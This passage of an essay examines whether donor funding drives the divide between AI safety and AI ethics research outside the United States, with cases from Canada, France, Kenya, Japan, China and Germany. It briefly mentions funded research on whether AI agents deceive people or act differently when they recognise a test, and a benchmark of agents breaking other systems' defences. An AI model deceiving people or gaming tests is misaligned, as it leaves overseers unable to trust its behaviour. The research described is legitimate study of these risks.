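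The case for public money is weaker than Canada's low level of division suggests. CIFAR's programme has put both sets of concerns under one label only since 2024. Before that, the national strategy mostly paid for AI research in general. It may have helped by giving good researchers secure university jobs, so that those who became interested in safety had less reason to leave. That would be an argument for funding universities, whatever the government called the subject.

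LawZero offers a way to test some of this. If separate institutions divide the fields, its staff should write with ethics researchers less often as it grows from 15 people towards 200. A study could compare the ratio of actual to expected links between the fields for authors at Mila and LawZero in 2022–2024 and 2027–2029. A fall would support the donors' critics, although most of the funding would be public by then. If the ratio held steady, LawZero's ties with Mila would probably be the reason.

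### Why the test is not clean

Canada's AI research is too closely tied to the United States to serve as a separate case. American foundations have supported the country's leading AI institute since 2017, and Canada's public funders also join foreign programmes. The Government of Canada (2025) announced C$1 million for Britain's Alignment Project, about 3% of a C$29 million total that includes money from Schmidt Sciences and Amazon. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board.

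Movement between the countries is a bigger problem. Hadfield has taken leave from Toronto and works at Johns Hopkins University, and Jacob Tsimerman is leaving Toronto to start his mathematical institute in California. A young Canadian who wants to work only with other safety researchers can apply to MATS or move to Berkeley without changing language and often with little visa trouble.

Emigration could make Canada look less divided than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Canada trains 100 safety researchers and 50 of them work with ethics colleagues. If 30 of the other 50 move to California, the share in Canada who work with ethics colleagues rises from 50% to 71% (50 of 70), even though nobody there has become more willing to collaborate. The Bay Area's share probably falls.

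Researchers could partly correct for this by assigning authors to the country where they earned their doctorates as well as the one where they work. If Canadian-trained safety researchers in California rarely write papers with ethics researchers, while those who stayed in Canada often do, either moving changed whom they work with or those who wanted a separate community left. Their papers from before the move would help to show which.

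## Funded safety organisations outside the English-speaking countries

It is harder to join the American safety field from Paris or Tokyo than from Canada, so grants to groups in such places are a better test of what donors add. If donors cause the split, their money should produce safety groups with little connection to local work on AI ethics, and there should be few such groups in countries where donors don't fund them.

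| Recipient | Place | Known safety money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CeSIA | Paris | $150,000 to start, then grants of unpublished size | Separate safety group with ties to public bodies |
| ILINA | Kenya | $294,000 to its coordinator | Separate training programme |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | Spanish-speaking countries | $212,510 | No visible effect |
| ETH Zürich | Switzerland | $130,000 | Ordinary university research |
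| ALIGN | Japan | Almost none | Separate safety group run by volunteers |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Basel, Berlin, then London | Over $2.2 million by 2022 | Separate safety group that left for London |

Kenya is a borderline case because English is one of its official languages. The grants are also small by American standards. The four grants to ILINA's coordinator, the Observatorio, ETH Zürich and a scholarship programme in Buenos Aires total about $714,000, or 2% of a single grant that Coefficient gave Redwood Research in 2025.

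### Two French groups

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, or CeSIA, came out of EffiSciences, a French organisation that had been teaching students about AI risk. CeSIA dates its founding to March 2024, but gave May in its funding request on Manifund. It planned to spend about $338,000 in its first year, most of it on salaries, and had already raised $150,000. The larger donors it later thanked include Longview, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden and a new Swedish foundation, but not Open Philanthropy.

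The teaching started well before these grants. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's director, has taught a university course on AI safety since 2022, and CeSIA's head of operations had earlier co-founded the French effective altruism organisation. By the time they asked for money, they had reached more than 1,000 students, steered about 30 of them towards safety careers and recruited at least 15 volunteers. The grants allowed an existing group to hire staff.

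CeSIA trains people much as the American field does. Its ten-day ML4Good bootcamps teach technical AI safety to people who may then apply for jobs in the field. Segerie (2026) lists former participants at MATS, LawZero, Mistral and the EU's AI Office. Erasmus+, the European Union's education programme, paid for some of the bootcamps with public money, although proponents of the funding explanation attribute such short, non-degree courses to private donors.

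The university course is taught in French at two of France's most selective institutions. It counts towards a degree, so academics from other fields had to accept it. CeSIA's public campaigning is also mainly in French, but its research papers are in English.

In its funding request, CeSIA listed a polarised debate as a risk to the project. It said that AI ethics and AI safety "are somewhat divided" and that it was already seeing "sparks of this" in France. Its remedy was to invite people with different views to the same events. The guests at its round tables included the data protection authority CNIL, the national testing laboratory LNE, Mistral and Mozilla, which funds AI ethics in the United States. However, most of these are regulators and companies, and appearing on a panel together does not commit them to a joint project.

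CeSIA also adapted its arguments to its audience. It calls AI safety a "socio-technical" problem, a term more common in AI ethics. Its speakers prefer to describe demonstrated failures and avoid theory such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence could pursue almost any goal. An ethics researcher would find such evidence easier to accept than a forecast.

There are two signs of wider contact. In 2025, Segerie, Yoshua Bengio and others published a paper at FAccT, an ethics conference, on which parts of safety research rival countries could work on together. CeSIA also started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 people signed, including 12 Nobel laureates. One of the laureates, the journalist Maria Ressa, known for her campaign against disinformation, presented it at the UN General Assembly. The call took up an idea from the European ethics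 debate, as Thomas Metzinger had used the phrase "red lines" in Brussels. However, signing a call takes little effort, and one conference paper is not much of a collaboration.

The publicity did not solve CeSIA's money problems either. According to Manifund's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* (2025), CeSIA wanted between $150,000 and $400,000 to turn the call into international agreements, and had raised nothing on the platform with nine days left.

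SaferAI came from the same circle, since its founder, Siméon Campos, also co-founded EffiSciences. Of the safety groups in these countries, it comes closest to having joined existing work on trustworthy AI. Campos serves as a technical expert in ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, the international and European bodies that write technical standards (OECD's *Siméon Campos*). SaferAI also rates how well AI companies manage risk. Its head of policy, Chloé Touzet, used to work on employment and social affairs at the OECD and wrote her doctorate on tax measures for people with low incomes (OECD's *Chloé Touzet*). Members of a standards committee have to agree on a text, so they can't simply ignore each other. But SaferAI takes part to argue for better management of risks from general-purpose models, and the two profiles don't show whether it works with anyone who studies discrimination.

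### Small grants in Africa and Latin America

Open Philanthropy gave Cecil Abungu $294,000 to run a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students and recent graduates from "across Anglophone Africa". Of these cases, this is the most direct attempt to spread the movement's ideas abroad, and the funder limited it to places where people could read those ideas in English.

Abungu coordinates ILINA, a programme that prepares Africans for work on extreme risks from AI. His recent research covers both algorithmic discrimination and the part poorer countries should play in governing catastrophic risks (LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*). One would not expect him to work on discrimination if donors' money had separated people from AI ethics. His students may still specialise, because their stipends are only for work on catastrophic risks.

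ILINA wants to pay each junior fellow $12,000, in line with other fellowships on existential risk. It was still $79,950 short of its goal, according to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*. Donations to ILINA go through BERI, a non-profit in Berkeley, so a count based on where organisations are registered would class them as American too. ILINA also presents it as a success that its members have joined leading fellowships and governance organisations. Many of these are abroad, so the programme may add to the field in Britain or California at least as much as in Kenya.

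A fellowship in Cape Town has more explicit plans to bridge AI ethics and AI safety. It costs about $20,500 per person and had money for six people when it asked for more. According to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the organisers intend to work with ILINA, the University of Cape Town and the Global Centre on AI Governance. The Centre is best known for an index that compares countries on responsible AI, including the protection of human rights. A joint project with the Centre would be good evidence against the idea that funding carries the split to other countries, but so far it is only a plan in a funding request.

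In Latin America, the grants have mostly been too small or too brief to separate AI safety researchers from AI ethics researchers. Open Philanthropy gave the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales $212,510 over two years for AI Risk Explorer, a website that collects information on AI risks for policymakers. A further $77,000 paid for six months of scholarships at the University of Buenos Aires, where established researchers supervised students' safety projects (Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina*). CeSIA credits a ten-day bootcamp in Brazil with starting or reviving four local groups in the region. If that is right, the bootcamp did more to create separate communities than either grant, though student groups can dissolve when their organisers graduate.

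### Grants to universities

The $130,000 grant to ETH Zürich funds a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break the defences that researchers have proposed for other AI systems. Florian Tramèr, a professor of computer science, leads the project, and his students will take ordinary degrees. He and his students would probably do similar work on public grants. The grant has had no visible effect on the split, and so small a sum for one benchmark could hardly have had any.

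Coefficient made a larger grant in Germany, giving $1 million to Maksym Andriushchenko, who joined the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen in September 2025 to set up a group called AI Safety and Alignment. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* says that he is also affiliated with a Max Planck institute and the city's AI centre. The group has its own name and subject, but it has colleagues in other fields nearby. The institute had hired him before the grant, so Coefficient was funding a decision that German academics had already made.

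The most interesting university recipient is Thilo Hagendorff in Stuttgart, who became known in AI ethics for a 2020 paper that compared ethics guidelines and criticised how little they changed in practice. Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences now fund his research on two central questions in AI safety, whether AI agents deceive people and whether models behave differently when they recognise a test (University of Stuttgart's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety*). He didn't have to leave his university or join a fellowship to take the money, and he can presumably go on talking to the same colleagues. That makes it harder for supporters of the funding explanation to argue that donors drew an ethicist away from his field.

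Much more public money is available for related subjects. Germany's Cyberagentur, a federal agency for security research, set aside €25 million for robust and secure machine learning. A German computer scientist has little need of an American donor to study attacks on models, but may well need one to study scheming.

### Japan's unpaid safety groups

Japan has an AI safety community with almost no donors. People there have met to discuss the subject since 2018, and AI Safety Tokyo was founded in January 2023. Its volunteer director, Esa Koskinen, spent about 120 hours collecting the finances of similar groups. His *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* lists Shiba AI Lab, which has around 35 researchers and papers at major machine learning conferences, and the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), which has six board members. It puts both their budgets at about zero. His figures for all the groups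 add up to roughly 100 people, some possibly counted twice, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time paid jobs between them.

Koskinen's explanation for the lack of grants is plausible, though he is asking for $2.1 million and so has a reason to stress how poor the groups are. He estimates that winning a grant from a Western funder takes 50 to 200 hours. Some people can't legally or practically accept foreign money because of visas, taxes or banking rules, and Japan had no organisation that could receive it for them. Others didn't know that they could apply. People close to him made 20 to 25 applications in 2026, and only small ones for event venues succeeded.

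A strict version of the funding explanation doesn't easily explain why about 100 people are interested enough to work on AI safety without pay. The American field still helped to produce them. Some had been through MATS or similar programmes before they moved to Japan, and others learned the subject from writing that donors had funded.

The lack of money does limit what they can build. Koskinen knows roughly a dozen people who came to Japan, did independent research for around six months, found no funding and left the field. The annual technical conference that his group ran in Tokyo in 2024 and 2025 moved to Oxford in 2026. He estimates that a researcher costs half as much to employ in Japan as in the United States, but donors have not taken advantage of this.

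ALIGN's leaders come from established institutions. Its chair, Koichi Takahashi, has posts at Keio University and the national research institute RIKEN, and its co-founder runs Araya, a technology company. In a presentation in June 2024, Takahashi (2024) gave ALIGN's founding date as September 2024, which must have been the planned date. According to Kadoi, a commenter on LessWrong, representatives of ALIGN, the government's AI Safety Institute and the AI Governance Association, which represents industry, all said at ALIGN's opening symposium that they wanted to work together. Such statements are common at opening events. Koskinen describes his community's cooperation with the government's institute, as of 2026, as mostly running events.

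None of this involves a well-known Japanese AI ethics group supporting or opposing the safety groups. The safety groups may get on well with ethics researchers, or the two sides may never have met. Koskinen says that politicians and the public have barely heard of extreme risks from AI, so ethics researchers may have seen no threat to their funding or influence.

Japan's AI Alignment Network has had a chapter on "intelligence symbiosis" since January 2026. The chapter's founder hopes that people and AI systems will live together and protect each other's well-being. This aim falls outside both the usual American work on keeping AI under control and the study of discrimination.

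### Chinese scientists and Concordia AI

China's safety community also seems to owe more to ideas than to foreign grants. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the China AI Safety and Development Association to concerns among a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Some leading figures later attended the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Foreign donors helped indirectly by funding the organisation that published the statement. But the scientists were already worried before they were invited to Bletchley, and the government's own priorities shaped what they set up.

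Concordia AI, the oldest of the Chinese groups counted earlier, calls itself a social enterprise and has offices in Beijing and Singapore. Its founder, Brian Tse, belongs to the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance and advises the World AI Conference, a large annual event in Shanghai. According to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, he is also an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of the British safety field, and used to advise the Partnership on AI, a forum that the American ethics donors support. Concordia also writes an English newsletter, AI Safety in China, whose October 2026 issues cover the effect of AI on jobs as well as cyberattacks and talks with the United States. Few American safety newsletters treat jobs as part of the same subject. The newsletter is for foreigners, though, and shows little about whom Concordia works with in Chinese.

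### State institutes

Governments outside the English-speaking countries have set up safety bodies without philanthropic money. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government agency for information technology, opened in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. Koskinen reports that its extra funding rose from about $2.4 million to about $56 million in a year. It had 31 staff in April 2026, and the prime minister has told it to aim for about 200, the size of its British counterpart.

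The institute's idea of safety is broad. Its 2024 guide to evaluating AI includes fairness, privacy and transparency, much like the European guidelines. But it gives no grants for ethics and safety researchers to share, and Japan's public funding for outside safety research mainly suits companies and consortia. Koskinen complains that the institute really exists to attract AI investors to the country, and that many of its leaders still work for large technology companies. It has written guides on testing and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) but has published no evaluation of a frontier model.

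France announced its own institute, INESIA, in January 2025. It is a network of existing public bodies, including the testing laboratory LNE and the cybersecurity agency ANSSI. The state paid for it, but it is not a clear example of safety work without EA money, because people at CeSIA, whom safety donors supported, were among those who argued for it. CeSIA had advised the government on setting up such a body and had close links with LNE.

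The same is true of Germany, though less clearly. Philip Fox and Anton Leicht of KIRA, a Berlin AI policy think tank, argued that Germany needed an AI safety institute because more and more countries had founded one, and Germany and Italy were left out of the international network (Fox and Leicht (2025), *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*). The German institute opened about eighteen months later. According to why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), the digital and interior ministries set it up after a decision by the National Security Council in June 2026. The Council's role suggests that fear of cyberattacks mattered more than Fox and Leicht's newspaper article.

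According to LawAI, the German institute unexpectedly divides its work between "security", covered by the federal cybersecurity office, and "safety", covered by the Federal Network Agency. Its full scope is still unsettled, and the government plans to widen it later. For now, its first concern is cybersecurity. Germany did much to promote trustworthy AI, but its officials built a separate body for the most advanced models without needing a donor to tell them to separate it from AI ethics.

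### Why the Center on Long-Term Risk left Berlin

The Center on Long-Term Risk went in the opposite direction to the grants. It studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on an enormous scale, for example through conflict between AI systems, and how to prevent it. According to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*, it opened in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute. It was part of the Effective Altruism Foundation, which worked first in Basel and then in Berlin.

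For a few years the Foundation tried to build a German-language movement. According to its plans for 2018 (Effective Altruism Foundation, 2017), it supported 32 local groups in the German-speaking countries, gave careers advice and intended to hold a conference in Berlin or Zürich. Three to four people worked on this, and five to nine on research. The Foundation had also raised about €3 million from poker players and poker companies since 2014. Two online poker sites had given more than $300,000, much of which went to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Like Tallinn, the Foundation sent some money from continental Europe to Berkeley and Oxford.

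The Foundation wrote that the German EA community was not as closely linked to top universities as the community elsewhere, and planned an academic advisory board to compensate. It expected to find its best recruits at weekend seminars for holders of student scholarships, the nearest German equivalent to Oxford or the Ivy League.

In 2018 the organisation now called the Center on Long-Term Risk gave up most of its German-speaking community work to concentrate on research, and in 2019 it moved its headquarters to London. According to its *Our plans for 2020* (2019), London would make it easier to attract and keep staff, and to collaborate with other researchers and EA organisations there and in Oxford. Six people moved into an office in Primrose Hill. In March 2020 the organisation dropped its old name, partly because "institute" is a protected term in Britain (Center on Long-Term Risk 2020).

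Moving raised the budget per job. The Foundation had budgeted 954,000 Swiss francs for 14 to 19 full-time jobs in 2018, or 50,000 to 68,000 each. The Center budgeted $994,000 for 7.4 jobs in 2020, about $134,000 each, when a franc was worth roughly a dollar. It attributed part of the increase to losing free office space in Berlin and to the cost of living in London. Some supporters also objected to the move, and the Center admitted that it had not always explained the decision carefully.

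The Center moved from Berlin to London, paying about twice as much per person to be near people who shared its interests. The move fits the lab explanation as well as the funding one, because DeepMind is also in London. But the Center mentions EA organisations and researchers, not DeepMind, in its reasons for moving.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave the Center's parent foundation $1 million over two years, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had added more than $1.2 million by June 2022. Also in 2019, Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, worked with the Center on guidelines for writing about the long-term future. The Center wrote its own guidelines to accompany his, advising authors to be more nuanced when they expressed pessimism about the future. The Center expected its guidelines to make major funders more interested in its subject. So the largest safety donor was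 involved in how a small European group presented its ideas, though the group seems to have wanted the help.

The Center also reports that it worked for four years to bridge a divide within the longtermist community, between people who worry mostly about extinction and people who worry mostly about suffering. Its plans don't mention AlgorithmWatch, which was also based in Berlin, or any other AI ethics group, so moving to London can't have separated it from colleagues in AI ethics.

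### Which claims these cases weaken

The cases of Japan and France weaken the claim that donors created the split, because people in both countries took up AI safety before anyone paid them to, and most of those in Japan still work without pay. Both cases fit better with the claim that money enlarged the split. CeSIA could hire staff and gained a role in European policy, while the Japanese groups lost a conference and some researchers for lack of money.

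The form of a grant also seems to matter, as it did in Montréal. Grants to groups and fellowships supported separate safety communities, however small, while grants to professors mostly paid for research inside existing departments. But donors may have found professors in Zürich and Stuttgart and volunteers in Paris, in which case the difference existed before the grants. Comparing people who just got into ML4Good with those who just missed out could help to tell these explanations apart, at least for France.

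The evidence is weaker for the claim that public money keeps AI ethics and AI safety together. The European Union helped pay for safety bootcamps, and Germany and Japan used public funds to build safety institutes without giving ethics researchers a central role in either.

These cases are not enough to determine whether safety funding would lead to a quarrel. The only direct evidence of friction is CeSIA's remark about sparks, and CeSIA had some reason to mention them because it was trying to raise money for round tables. In the United States, the large safety grants began in 2015, people were writing about hostile factions by 2018, and the public fight over the pause letter came in 2023. If a French split took the same three to eight years from CeSIA's founding, it would appear between 2027 and 2032.
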